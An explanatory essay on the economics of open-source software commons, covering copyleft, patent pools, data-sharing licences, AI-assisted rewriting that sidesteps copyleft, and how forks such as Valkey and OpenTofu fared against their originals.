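Economists call such things complementary assets, meaning whatever else a firm needs to make money from an idea, such as factories, distribution, hardware or existing customers. The standard account goes back to a 1986 article by David Teece. In the version that *Open Sourcing as a Profit-Maximizing Strategy for Downstream Firms* gives, a firm does best when it tightly controls one thing that customers cannot do without, and everything else they need is cheap or free. The copying delay may hardly matter to a taker with assets like these, because it can win the customers even while the commons stays ahead in capability. Companies that sell other people's open software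 as an online service have done well this way.

The same assets can make a firm generous. IBM supported Linux partly to reduce Microsoft's profits from Windows and partly to sell more of its own computers, as it hoped to do. In 2011 Facebook launched the Open Compute Project, which publishes designs for data-centre hardware that Facebook had previously bought from suppliers. Free riders are useful here because when another company orders machines built to the free design, manufacturers produce more of them and the price falls for everybody, including Facebook. Software doesn't have this effect, since extra copies cost nothing to make.

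So complementary assets weaken a commons in the contest for users, but may strengthen it in the contest for ideas.

### Rivals who shared anyway

Profit-seeking competitors shared technical knowledge long before software existed. The economic historian Robert Allen found that English iron firms did so between 1850 and 1875. Ironmasters saved a great deal of fuel by building taller blast furnaces and blowing in hotter air. Their employees published the designs and results or presented them at professional meetings, a practice Allen called collective invention.

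Alessandro Nuvolari found something similar in the mines of Cornwall, which flooded easily and needed steam engines to pump out the water. After James Watt's patent expired, the engineer Richard Trevithick developed a high-pressure engine in 1812 and let anyone use the design for free. Other engineers improved it and published what they had done in a monthly journal. A group of mine managers had founded the journal to spread good practice quickly among competing mines.

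Von Hippel, who retells both cases, thinks a firm can seldom keep an improvement to itself for long. Most secrets leak, so the firm must usually choose between sharing now, with some credit for it, and losing the secret a little later. The builders of blast furnaces, for example, worked for one ironmaster after another and knew all the designs. And if several firms know the same thing, the one with the least to lose from publishing it effectively decides for all of them.

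Firms that build Linux into their devices give more practical reasons. In a survey that Maurer and Scotchmer cite, 61% of hardware firms released code so that others would keep sharing code with them, and 60% because outsiders would help find and fix bugs. According to von Hippel, these manufacturers freely shared improvements to the software they all used. They also shared much of the code for their own equipment, but only after a delay.

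None of this shows that rivals normally share, because researchers looked for examples of sharing and wrote about the ones they found. In one study that does give a rate, users of library search software had shared 56% of their modifications. Those who hadn't shared mostly lacked a convenient place to do it or thought nobody would be interested. But libraries don't compete much. When von Hippel's colleagues studied four groups of sports enthusiasts who built their own equipment, members of the two more competitive groups were less willing to share.

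Stein's *Conversations among Competitors* (2008) explains when such sharing can last. In the paper's model, two rivals take turns having ideas, and each can have a new one only after hearing the other's latest. Staying silent protects an idea but ends the conversation, because the other has nothing to build on.

A simplified version of Stein's model shows the condition. Ann and Ben each own a bakery. Knowing an idea is worth 1 to Ann, but she loses *θ* if Ben knows it too. *θ* is 0 if they serve entirely different customers and close to 1 if they compete for the same ones. After either shares an idea, the other has a further idea with probability *p*.

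Ann has just had an idea. Telling Ben costs her *θ*. With probability *p*, Ben then has an idea and tells her, which is worth 1 − *θ* to her because they both know it. With probability *p* again, this gives her another idea, worth 1, and she faces the same choice as before. If *V* is what she gains by sharing rather than staying silent, then

*V* = −*θ* + *p*(1 − *θ*) + *p*²(1 + *V*), which gives *V* = (*p* − *θ*) / (1 − *p*).

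Sharing is therefore worthwhile as long as *p*, the chance of getting another idea out of the conversation, is greater than *θ*, the fraction of an idea's value that competition destroys. If *p* is 0.6 and *θ* is 0.4, Ann gains half an idea by talking. If the bakeries compete harder and *θ* rises to 0.8, she loses half an idea by talking and is better off keeping quiet.

The conversation must also have no known end. If Ann and Ben knew which idea would be the last, whoever had it would keep it secret. The other would see this coming and stop sharing one step earlier, and so on back to the beginning. Balletta and Tesoriere's firms likewise stopped sharing when only one stage of research was left.

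This discipline works only if a participant who goes silent loses access to the others' ideas. When Ben stops talking, Ann stops too. But on a public mailing list, a company can read everything and never post, and the conversation continues because other people answer. Stein's model can explain why contributors keep sharing with each other, but the incentive it describes doesn't stop a company from only listening.

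Stein also looks at a chain of conversations, in which Ann talks to Ben, Ben to a third person, and so on. Rough ideas can travel far along the chain, while more valuable ones tend to stay within small groups. If that is right, the secrets missing from a commons are worth more than the average idea in it, and the delay model makes the commons look better than it is by simply counting ideas.

### If an AI does the copying

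The work described in this section mostly takes skilled people's time. Coding agents, AI systems that can read, write and test software with little supervision, could greatly reduce that time. Re-fitting a private patch looks like an ideal job for an agent, because the old code, the new code and the history of changes are all available as text, and tests show whether the result works. An agent could also explain an unfamiliar program to a company that has never worked on it. The company would then be close to Cohen and Levinthal's extreme case, in which a firm's own research doesn't help it absorb other people's research.

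Some of the delay would remain. An agent can't read about a plan the maintainers have only discussed over lunch. Testing a new kernel on a company's real workload takes machines and time, no matter how quickly someone wrote the patch.

The Linux Foundation's survey is the most recent evidence. In late 2025, when many programmers were already using AI tools, organisations still reported spending an average of 60 hours per private fork on each release, so the tools had not made the work negligible. But a single average can't show whether the hours were falling, or how they differed between organisations with and without agents. A proper test would compare the time needed to re-fit the same patches with and without an agent. The studies of absorptive capacity and of learning by contributing use data that end in 1977 and 2009, and Google's engineers gave their second talk in 2021, so none of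 these sources can show how much of the delay remains.

Faster copying does not necessarily put free riders ahead, because agents might also help contributors to the commons rediscover what defectors have kept secret.

The effect on contributions worries me more. Many companies share their patches because maintaining them alone is a nuisance. If an agent can re-fit nine thousand patches over a weekend, that reason mostly disappears. Agents would also make it easier to prepare a patch for the shared project, and Google's engineers had complained that upstream reviewers could turn a small patch into a much larger job. But a company that no longer needs to share its patches would do so only if it wanted to or the commons required it.

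## Sharing only with those who share back

A commons can make sharing a condition of using its work. How well this works depends on what the commons can withhold from a company that breaks the condition, whether anyone would notice, and what would happen to the company then. If the recipe site only asks restaurants to post their own recipes, it withholds nothing from those that don't, because anyone can still read the site. Its operators also can't tell which restaurants use its recipes, and they can't do much about those that don't post their own.

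### What a fence changes

Evolutionary biologists face a similar puzzle with animals that help their group in ways that lower their own chances of surviving or reproducing. Within any group, animals that accept help and give none do better than the helpers. But groups with many helpers grow faster than groups with few, so helpers can become more common overall even while their share of every group shrinks.

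In an invented example, 200 firms are split into two separate pools of 100, and each firm starts with sales of $1 million. Eighty firms share their improvements in the first pool, and 20 do in the second. Each firm's sales grow by $5 million times the fraction of its pool that shares, and sharing costs a firm $0.5 million.

| | Sales of a firm that shares | Sales of a free rider | Sharing firms' part of all sales, before and after |
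|---|---|---|---|
| First pool | $4.5 million | $5 million | 80%, then 78% |
| Second pool | $1.5 million | $2 million | 20%, then 16% |
| Both pools added up | | | 50%, then 60% |
| One merged pool | $3 million | $3.5 million | 50%, then 46% |

Free riders grow faster in both pools, but the firms that share end up with more of the total because most of them are in the pool that does well. If the two pools merge and everyone benefits from everyone's work, the firms that share end up with less.

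An open-access commons is like the merged pool. Keeping outsiders out of the first pool would help, but the 20 free riders already inside do better than anyone else there, and they will slowly take over if nobody removes them. So a commons that excludes outsiders also needs a way to find and expel members who stop sharing.

### Copyleft and its gaps

Copyleft enforces sharing through copyright law, which forbids people to copy or adapt a program without the owner's permission. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which covers Linux, gives everyone that permission in advance, on the condition that anyone who distributes a modified version offers its source code to the recipients under the same licence. A company that distributes a modified version without offering the source has no permission to do so and infringes copyright.

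This has worked in practice. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026) recounts that in the Katzer case, a US court treated a breach of an open-source licence as copyright infringement. It also describes companies that sold products containing GPL code without offering the source, and often settled by releasing it. Such breaches are fairly easy to notice because anyone who buys the product can search its software for traces of the shared code.

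In the delay model, copyleft shortens the leak delay without excluding anyone from the commons, because a defector must publish its improvements when it releases its product. In the earlier example, the commons produced 100 ideas a year, the defector produced 20, and the copying delay was three months. The commons led by 5 ideas, or 15 days, when the defector's secrets lasted a year. If the defector must publish after five weeks instead, the lead grows to 23 ideas, or about ten weeks.

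But the duty begins only when somebody distributes the program. A restaurant that adapts the site's recipes for a cookbook would have to share them, while one that only serves the food would not. Google doesn't give its search users copies of its private Linux kernel, so the GPL did not require it to publish its 9,000 patches. As more software runs on its owner's servers, the GPL covers less of it.

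The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) requires a company that modifies a program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the modified source. This duty is hard to enforce because outsiders can't see what the company runs on its servers. A company can also keep its own code secret by putting it in a separate program that only exchanges messages with the shared one. Some companies found that even the AGPL did not protect them from large cloud providers, and abandoned open licences.

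### Please, or hard power

Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, used to favour permissive licences because they let the most people use a work with the least trouble. He switched to copyleft in 2025, according to The Block's *Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin advocates for 'copyleft' software publishing* (2025). Large companies such as Google and Huawei now use open source routinely, so copyleft's sharing condition is less likely to deter them. Meanwhile, the cryptocurrency business has become more "mercenary", and fewer people publish their code just to be nice. Buterin thinks asking people to share is no longer enough and that projects also need some "hard power", which means reserving part of the shared code for people who publish their own.

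Buterin also argues, in *When open source becomes mainstream, why do I abandon permissive licensing*, that if a party with twice the resources makes more than twice the progress, its advantage grows every year. Suppose a party twice as large as its rival pulls ahead by another 1% a year, one four times as large by 2%, and one eight times as large by 3%. A party that starts twice as large would then be about four times as large after 50 years, 18 times after 100 and 360 times after 150.

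Buterin thinks ideas used to spread fast enough to prevent this, because people changed jobs, countries traded and spies stole secrets. Faster progress, and products that customers can use but not inspect, have weakened that protection. Governments could force companies to share, but they tend to favour their own industries. Copyleft treats everyone alike and needs no official to decide who should share what.

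Copyleft influences only those who want the shared code, and a company 18 times as large as anyone else can write its own. So the condition has the least effect on the company that is the main concern in the argument about size, unless the commons becomes too valuable for even that company to do without.

Requiring people to share back also puts some of them off. Martin Fink, then HP's chief technology officer, told a Linux conference in 2015 that the industry should make copyleft its default. But HP had just launched OpenSwitch, an operating system for network equipment, under a permissive licence. According to Willis (2015), in *Permissive licenses, community, and copyleft*, HP had no choice because its partner companies' lawyers would not have signed up otherwise.

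The same thing happened to chardet, a widely used tool that works out which character set a text uses. It is written in the programming language Python, and in 2015 Python's developers considered adding it to the standard library, which ships with every copy of Python. Meeker explains in *The Chardet Controversy* that they gave up because chardet had a copyleft licence and the library accepts only permissive ones.

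Fink replied that permissive projects become harder to hold together after they become popular. Some participants are always trying to build something proprietary on the side, so the project needs committees and boards to keep it together. Fink argued that nobody in a copyleft project like Linux has a reason to keep part of the work private. Google's kernel is a counterexample, but the claim is more plausible for companies that sell copies of their software.

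Whether a condition helps therefore depends on how many users it drives away. Suppose 100 firms would use a program under a permissive licence, and 20 of them would contribute. Under copyleft, 60 of the firms stay away, but 24 of the other 40 contribute. The commons then has more contributors, which helps it stay ahead in capability, but less than half as many users.

### Would firms still invest?

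A company that must publish its improvements may decide not to make any. *Open Source Without Free-Riding* (Modica, 2012) works out when firms would invest anyway. In the model, many firms sell slightly different products to customers with strong preferences between them. Each firm pays for private research and chooses how much to contribute to a common input, such as an operating system, which a GPL-like licence keeps open to all. A better common input makes everyone's private research more likely to succeed. Successful research lowers a firm's costs, and the firms then compete on price.

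Let *q* be the fraction of firms whose research succeeds. If all firms spend the same on private research, each one's expected profit before research costs is

*t*/*n*² + *A* × *q*(1 − *q*),

where *n* is the number of firms, *t* measures how strongly customers prefer particular products, and *A* is larger when success saves more money. The second part is what research adds. If *A* is $1 million, it comes to $160,000 when a fifth of the firms succeed and $250,000 when half do. When all of them succeed it is zero, because competition passes the whole saving on to customers.

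Firms gain from a better commons only while some are ahead of others. In Modica's equilibrium, every firm contributes something, but they stop contributing before half of them succeed. Total contributions rise with the number of firms and the size of the saving.

Under some conditions, the firms together invest more than a monopolist would if it owned the common input and sold it to all of them. Modica uses this comparison to represent Linux against Windows. The monopolist has more to gain because it collects from every firm, but any single team runs short of good ideas, so each further improvement costs it more. If *z* improvements cost a team *z*², one team pays 10,000 for 100 improvements, while ten teams making 10 each pay 1,000 in total.

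Much of this depends on two assumptions. The first is that an initial small contribution costs almost nothing, so every firm has a reason to make one. The second is that no firm can do much work on the common input in private. Modica expects that others would detect such work from the firm's resulting advantage and that the community would complain loudly. Google, however, did a great deal of private work for more than a decade. Modica also notes that if the common input helps private research only a little, nobody contributes.

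Free riding might do less harm than it seems to. In one economic model, two firms sell commercial versions of the same open program, and the quality of each version depends on both shared code and the firm's private additions. The firms free ride on each other's compulsory contributions, but the products can still be good, and both profits and the benefit to customers can be higher as a result. Programmers in the model have their own reason to contribute, because firms look at their open-source work when hiring.

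Both models describe competition between firms that all use the commons. They give some reason to expect that compulsory sharing won't stop investment, but they don't show that the commons would beat a strong rival that never joins.

### Patents, genes and viruses

A commons can also withhold protection from lawsuits. Small software companies often fear infringing patents they have never heard of. In 2005 IBM and the Open Source Development Labs, an industry group, set up a patent pool called The Commons. This type of patent commons lets any firm use the patents for free if it promises not to enforce its own rights against the other beneficiaries. A breach is easy to notice because one of the beneficiaries is sued.

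In *Patent Commons, Thickets, and Open Source Software Entry by Start-Up Firms*, Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman (2013) searched the press releases of 2,054 American software start-ups for new open-source products. When the pool's patent claims in a market grew by 10%, the rate at which start-ups entered it with open-source products rose by 1.3% to 2.9%. The effect appeared only in markets where inventions build heavily on earlier ones and a few firms own most of the patents, where start-ups are presumably most afraid of being sued.

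IBM might have donated patents in markets that were about to grow anyway. Wen and colleagues found no effect among products with proprietary licences, which makes this less likely. They also tested the years before the pool existed and found no effect from 1999 to 2003, but they did find one in 2004, the year before it began. They attribute it to IBM's other public support for open source after the software company SCO sued IBM over Linux in 2003. If so, part of the measured effect comes from the reassurance that IBM was on the start-ups' side rather than from the patents themselves.

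The Eco-Patent Commons, another pool, founded in 2008, did worse. Wen and colleagues cite a study that found no significant increase in how often other patents cited the donated ones. Companies may be donating mainly patents they don't need.

Geneticists tried something closer to copyleft. The International HapMap Project, which started in 2002, mapped common genetic differences between people and published its data as it went. Its scientists feared that a company would combine the data with its own and patent the result in a way that stopped everybody else from using the data. So at first, anyone who wanted the detailed data had to click to accept a licence. Users promised not to restrict other people's access through patents, and to share the data only with people who had made the same promise.

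Patents are public, so the project could have spotted a violation. But a contract binds only those who agree to it, so the licence didn't bind someone who simply got the data from a careless colleague. The licence also kept the data out of public databases that had no such terms. It was useful mainly while the map was incomplete, and the project dropped it at the end of 2004, when so much had been published that a patent of the feared kind had become unlikely.

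GISAID, a database of virus sequences that opened in 2008, still admits only users who accept its terms. Laboratories, especially in poorer countries, had been reluctant to publish sequences of flu viruses because others might use the data to write papers or develop vaccines and leave the laboratories out. GISAID's users must register under their own names, credit the laboratories that supplied the data, try to collaborate with them, and not pass the data on to outsiders. These terms evidently did not discourage laboratories from sharing, since they uploaded more than 15 million sequences during the coronavirus pandemic.

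Enforcement has caused more trouble. In March 2023 a group of scientists analysed sequences from the Wuhan market where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Chinese researchers had uploaded the sequences to GISAID, which accused the group of breaking its terms by getting ahead of the researchers who had collected the data, and suspended the group's access. The scientists replied that they had offered to collaborate, and GISAID soon restored their access. The duty to try to collaborate is vague, and GISAID wrote the rule, judged the case and controlled access to the data. Because losing that access in a pandemic is a strong penalty for a virologist, it is all the more important who makes the decision.

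### When an AI rewrites the code

Copyright protects how a program is written, but not what it does, so a company has always been free to write its own program that does the same thing. The careful way to do this is a clean room, in which one team studies the original and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues that copyleft always relied on such rewriting being so expensive that companies would rather comply with the license.

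In March 2026 chardet became the test case. Its licence was the LGPL, a milder version of the GPL that lets closed programs use a library but requires changes to the library itself to stay open. Dan Blanchard, who had published every release since 2012, had long wanted a permissive licence. He had Anthropic's model Claude rewrite the whole program, and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the permissive MIT licence. Two days later Mark Pilgrim, who wrote the original in 2006 and had left the public internet in 2011, returned to object.

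Pilgrim argued that people who knew the old code well could not simply declare the new version independent, and that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard answered that a clean room is only a means to an end. Claude had started from an empty folder and had been told not to use LGPL code. The code plagiarism detector JPlag found at most 1.29% similarity with the previous release.

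Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, reports that Claude did look at the old source code at one point, and that its training data surely included earlier versions. But nobody has identified any protected code from the old versions in the new one. Richard Fontana, an expert on open-source licences, therefore saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, and Meeker, a lawyer, thinks he is probably right. No court appears to have ruled on the dispute.

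JPlag's score is weak evidence either way. Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, had coding agents rewrite six copyleft programs with access to the original code. No human edited the code. In a first set of 15 runs, every rewrite passed a fixed set of tests after the agents repaired it, and the initial rewriting took a median of 18 minutes.

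In a further 54 runs, the agents had to redesign the program from scratch. Although they had access to the original, similarity to it fell below 25% in 42 runs, including six where it fell below 5%. Luck played a large part in the scores, since Moumoula and colleagues ran each of 18 combinations of agent and program three times with the same instructions, and in seven combinations the scores fell on both sides of 25%.

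Each of these programs had fewer than 10,000 lines, and the tests exercised only 20% to 58% of the original code. Linux is thousands of times larger, and a subtle error in an operating system can be very expensive. So the experiment shows evasion has become cheap for small programs, which include many of the libraries other software depends on.

Better detectors might help, but existing ones do badly. In *Launder-Bench*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) had an agent describe what a program does, hid the source, and had the agent rebuild the program from the description. They then tested whether standard tools could link the rebuilt program to the original. The best tool that could handle all the programs would rate a related pair as more similar than an independent pair from the same field about 66% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. When tools had to pick the source out of 20 candidates,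 the best one ranked it first 22% of the time. The source both ranked first and stood out from the resemblance that independent programs have anyway in at most 2% of cases.

A lawsuit could still uncover the truth, because a court can order a company to hand over the records of what its agent read, but somebody has to suspect the company first.

Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's newer Macs, began moving from the MIT licence to the GPL in November 2026, after outsiders had tried to take over its work and sell it. According to Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026), some had copied unfinished code without credit, and others had used language models to disguise where it came from. The project hopes to repeat the experience of Wine, which runs Windows programs on other systems and adopted copyleft in 2002 because of similar worries. The GPL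 should help against companies that sell the code openly, but it adds little against the disguised copies, because the copiers already ignored the MIT licence's requirement to give credit.

Meeker doubts that many companies will rewrite code just to escape copyleft. The rewritten program is in effect a fork, which somebody has to maintain and customers have to trust, and complying with the licence is usually cheaper. That argument is weaker if an agent can also do the maintenance, or can rewrite each new release.

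Proprietary companies are exposed to rewriting too. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes how the developer Brandon Thomas reportedly used Claude to help build open-source versions of seven of Adobe's programs for editing pictures and video. Thomas says they rely on public specifications and observing how Adobe's software behaves. In the delay model, easy rewriting therefore has two effects. It lets defectors escape copyleft, so their improvements can stay secret for a year again instead of five weeks. It also lets the commons rebuild whatever a rival's product visibly does, which shortens the leak delay. A permissive project gets only the second effect, because its license never required anyone to share back.

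A rival can still hide what outsiders can't observe, such as how it trained a model or runs its servers. AI-written code is a further problem, because a copyleft licence works only if somebody owns the copyright. FSFE's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) sets out the principle that only a natural person can be an author, so copyleft may protect less of a project as more of its code comes from AI with little human creative input.

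### When an AI learns from the code

An AI company can also take from the software commons by training a model on millions of programs, without rewriting any one of them, and selling access to the model. The GPL's condition applies to modified versions of a program, and it is far from clear that a model counts as one.

Programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over this kind of use. They complained that Copilot, a coding assistant trained on public code, could reproduce their work without their names or licence terms. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected the part of the case based on a ban on removing copyright notices. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) holds that Copilot creates new works that never had notices, rather than removing notices from existing copies.

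The ruling did not cover the programmers' claims for breach of contract, which were not part of the appeal, or whether the companies had removed notices before training. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes the head of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the list of approved licences, as saying that whether the companies honoured the licences "is still before the district court".

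Even a rule against near-copies of copyleft code might not ensure that those who use shared code share back. *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (2025) found that ChatGPT produced code close enough to copyleft code to risk a violation in at most 3.35% of cases. Newer models may behave differently, but if that figure is roughly right, such a rule would not affect most of what a model has learned.

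To share only with those who share back, a software commons would have to withhold something other than published code. Contributors already get early notice of changes and quicker answers from maintainers. A project could reserve both for companies that share, or offer them compute that others have to buy. But to keep early plans from everyone else, it would have to discuss them in private, and would lose the strangers who now read those discussions and send in fixes.

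## Breakaway copies and proprietary rivals in software

Programmers who are unhappy with an open-source project can copy its code in minutes and continue developing it under another name. At first this copy, called a fork, works as well as the original, but most users have never heard of it, and other companies that wrote add-ons for the original may not test them on the fork. Old bug reports and mailing lists are harder to copy than code. Above all, somebody has to maintain the fork, and the people who know the code best already work on the original.

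The delay model may explain why the maintainers matter so much. When copying takes both sides equally long, the lead is the difference in their yearly output times the delay in years. If maintainers who produce 60 ideas a year leave to start a fork and those who produce 40 stay, the fork leads by only 5 ideas while copying takes three months. As the two versions drift apart, code written for one stops fitting the other, and copying takes longer. Once it takes two years, the fork leads by 40 ideas. So we should expect the side with most of the active maintainers to win, and to pull further ahead as the versions diverge.

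### How forks turn out

Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, searched English Wikipedia for every software fork it mentioned in August 2011. They counted a project as a fork only if it had a new name, its own website and mailing lists, and a separate group of developers. They found 220 forks and learned what had happened to nearly all of them. Both projects were still active in 44% of cases, only the fork in 30%, only the original in 14%, and neither in 9%. In the other 3%, the two had merged again.

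This result looks encouraging for forks partly because 44 of them were started in response to the original's developers giving up or seeming about to. Among the rest, only the fork died in 30 cases, and only the original died in 21.

A later study had very different results. GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code, listed 47 million copies as forks in June 2019, but most are working copies in which somebody prepares a change to send back. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, wrote a program to find the real breakaways. It looked for signs such as a new name, more than a year of separate work or several contributions from outsiders, and discarded copies that fewer than three users had marked with a star. The program identified 15,306 breakaways. Zhou and colleagues checked 300 of these by hand and judged 14 to be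 mistakes.

Of these forks, 14,254 had split from an active project. The fork outlived the original in 51% of these cases and did not in 44%. Both were still active in only 5%, compared with 44% of all the forks in the Wikipedia study.

Differences between the samples probably account for much of the gap. A fork that ends after a month seldom gets into an encyclopedia, while GitHub holds thousands of small projects that may end when one person loses interest. But the GitHub sample also leaves out most failures, because only 0.2% of the 47 million copies had three stars or more. It leaves out some large forks too. *Forking Without Clicking* (2020) points out that several full copies of Linux on GitHub don't carry the fork label, because kernel developers copy the code with a different tool. Neither study therefore gives a new fork's odds, but both show that forks outlive originals often enough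 to worry an owner.

Zhou and colleagues also interviewed 18 maintainers of forks. More than half had first meant to contribute to the original project, and split off after its maintainers ignored or rejected their changes. Many didn't see themselves as competitors, since they served different users. Several said they would like to keep exchanging code with the original, but few did. Only 16% of forks whose original was still active had ever exchanged code with it, which fits the expectation that copying slows after a split.

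### Do users follow the maintainers?

The best-known splits mostly support the idea that shared projects can stay ahead. OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, belonged to Sun Microsystems until Oracle bought Sun in 2010. That autumn, many of its contributors left to start LibreOffice, and the main Linux distributions switched to the fork. Oracle soon gave up and handed OpenOffice to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Apache was still publishing occasional updates in 2025, but LibreOffice had long had far more developers, even though OpenOffice's famous name still brought it downloads.

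XFree86 was the program that drew windows on most Linux screens. In 2004 its leaders adopted a licence that conflicted with the GPL. Developers and companies backed a fork, X.Org, and work on XFree86 eventually stopped.

In 2014, the company Joyent controlled Node.js, which lets programmers use the web language JavaScript on servers. Late that year, several leading developers started a fork called io.js because they wanted more say in decisions. The two projects merged in 2015. The combined project took its code and more open decision-making from io.js, and its name from Node.js.

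An original project can also win its users back. Linux developers once maintained their own version of the GNU project's libc, a library of basic functions that almost every program needs. They dropped it when GNU improved the original. According to Robles and González-Barahona, GNU could not adopt some of the fork's improvements because nobody could establish who had written them.

People may remember these famous cases because the story is so neat. More recent forks have survived with hardly any of the original project's maintainers.

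### When the owner closes the project

Many open-source projects belong to a company whose staff write most of the code. If the company also has the necessary rights to outsiders' contributions, it can publish new versions under a stricter licence. It cannot withdraw the open licence from earlier versions, so anybody can start a fork from the last open one.

*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) compared three projects where this happened. Elasticsearch searches large collections of text, such as a shop's catalogue. Terraform sets up a company's servers from a written description. Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so that websites can reach it quickly. The table combines that paper's counts with an update from *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability* (Foster, 2026).

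| | Elasticsearch | Terraform | Redis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner drops the open licence | February 2021 | August 2023 | March 2024 |
| Fork starts | OpenSearch, April 2021 | OpenTofu, September 2023 | Valkey, March 2024 |
| Regular contributors in the year before | 67 staff, 3 outsiders | 21 staff, 2 outsiders | 6 staff, 12 outsiders |
| Regular contributors afterwards | 65 staff, 2 outsiders | 24 staff, 2 outsiders | 7 staff, no outsiders |
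| Fork's regular contributors in its first year | 9 | 31 | 52 |
| Owner adds an open licence again | August 2024 | Not by March 2026 | May 2025 |

A regular contributor here is anyone with at least ten commits (recorded changes to the code) to Elasticsearch or OpenSearch, or at least five to the others. The "afterwards" figures cover a year, or six months for Redis.

All three owners gave much the same reason: they paid for the development, while other companies, especially large cloud providers, sold the program as a service and did little of the work. Contribution figures for Elasticsearch support this. In the year before the change, staff of its owner, Elastic, wrote 96% of the lines added, and regular outside contributors wrote less than 1%. Amazon, which already had data centres and customers, was selling Elasticsearch as a service, so Elastic could have the better version and still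 lose the income that paid for its development.

The complaint is weaker for Redis. In the year before the change, regular contributors from outside made 54% of the commits and the owner's staff made 28%, although the staff added far more lines, partly through a few very large commits. The outsiders worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson. But according to Techzine, Amazon held back a patch for finding the busiest parts of a cluster of servers, which it later contributed to Valkey.

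Closing a project may not solve the owner's problem. Foster cites an analysis in which the research firm RedMonk looked at several companies after such a change and found no sign that it had improved their financial results.

### Surviving without the old maintainers

What happened to Redis is consistent with the older cases. All of its regular outside contributors stopped contributing, and most of them moved to Valkey. Of the 52 people counted as working on Valkey in its first year, 22 had worked on Redis before.

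None of the regular contributors to OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, had contributed to Terraform itself. More than 100 companies signed a manifesto asking Terraform's owner, HashiCorp, to reverse its licence change, but the fork's regular contributors came from only 11 organisations, and one company, Spacelift, wrote more than half of the new code. OpenSearch, a fork of Elasticsearch, started with a little more experience, since nine people who had contributed to Elasticsearch in its last year under an open-source licence later worked on the fork, five of them Amazon employees. So a fork can do without the old maintainers if companies that depend on the program pay other people to learn it.

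The breakaway copies have survived, but the owners who kept their staff seem to have developed their software faster. Judging by Foster's figures, all of OpenTofu's contributors together added about 160,000 lines in its first year, while HashiCorp's regular contributors added 672,000 to Terraform in roughly the same period. In the year to autumn 2024, OpenSearch gained about 380,000 lines, while Elastic's staff added 2.6 million to Elasticsearch. Lines of code are a crude measure, because reformatting a file can add thousands and some work happens outside the main repositories that Foster counted, but the gaps are large, at about four and seven times.

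Valkey is the exception. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) found that Valkey received slightly more commits than Redis in all but two months of 2025, from somewhat more people and many more companies. Amazon supplied 30 of the contributors. Redis has recovered some ground since its original author, Salvatore Sanfilippo, returned as one of its main contributors. RedMonk discloses that Amazon and Google are its clients and Redis is not, but anyone can check the commit counts.

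Other counts of Valkey's contributors are harder to compare. Valkey (2026) reported 346 for 2025, but that includes people who only reported a problem.

Users have moved too. AWS's *Valkey turns two* describes Valkey as the default choice at nearly every large cloud provider. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an interest in Valkey, but customers without one have also switched. Linuxiac's *US Government's Cloud.gov Drops Redis in Favor of Valkey* (2026) reports that the US government's hosting platform requires existing users to move by 15 January 2027. Foster, who uses GitHub stars as a rough guide to usage, finds that people still use both the originals and the forks in all three cases. The originals lost more users where a group of companies had started the fork at the Linux Foundation, as with OpenTofu and Valkey.

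Redis's return to an open licence gives it an advantage in copying. Valkey kept the old permissive licence, so Redis may use Valkey's code. Redis now uses the AGPL, a copyleft licence, so Valkey can't take Redis's code without accepting the AGPL's conditions. In the delay model, this gives Redis a shorter copying delay than Valkey, so Valkey's contributors have to produce more than Redis's to stay level.

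### Who defected?

If the defector is the side that stopped sharing on the old terms, the owner defected in all three cases and the fork became the commons. That seems fair for Redis, because its owner had promised in 2018 that the program would always keep its permissive licence, and much of the work came from people who relied on that.

Both sides of the Elasticsearch dispute have a case. Until 2021 Amazon took far more from the project than it gave, and Elastic then closed the project to stop this. OpenSearch, Amazon's breakaway copy, was at first a commons mostly in the legal sense, because Amazon owned it and employed seven of its nine regular contributors. By 2024 the number of regular contributors from outside Amazon had risen from two to six, and that September Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation.

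Terraform is the oddest case. In its last open year, its two regular contributors from outside HashiCorp added 84 lines between them. The companies behind OpenTofu had relied on HashiCorp's work without contributing, and they became maintainers only after HashiCorp left the commons and the program was no longer free to them.

### The threat of leaving

Zhou and colleagues note that the mere threat of a fork may get project leaders to deal with complaints they would otherwise ignore. Successful threats leave little trace, so nobody knows how often this happens.

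Between 2018 and late 2024, companies moved about 18 projects from open licences to closed ones, and Foster found lasting forks of only five. MongoDB, a database company, started the trend in 2018, and no fork followed. The threat of a fork did not stop these companies from changing their licences.

The threat of a breakaway copy seems most credible when outsiders already know the code. Redis lost all of its regular outside contributors and restored an open licence after 13 months. Elastic had few such contributors to lose and took three and a half years. HashiCorp also had few, and it had not restored Terraform's open licence by March 2026. With only three cases, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, and Sanfilippo's return may have mattered just as much at Redis.

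A fork also needs enough people to maintain it. Redict, another fork of Redis, closed in November 2026. Linuxiac's *Redict Redis Fork Shuts Down as Valkey Gains Ground* (2026) attributes this to the lack of a sustainable community and partly to Valkey's success. Coding agents should make a small fork easier to maintain, and so make the threat of forking more credible, but they did not save Redict. Valkey, which already had a community, had its busiest quarter yet in 2026. Pham (2026), in *ValkeyConf 2026*, credits AI-assisted coding with speeding up the new work.

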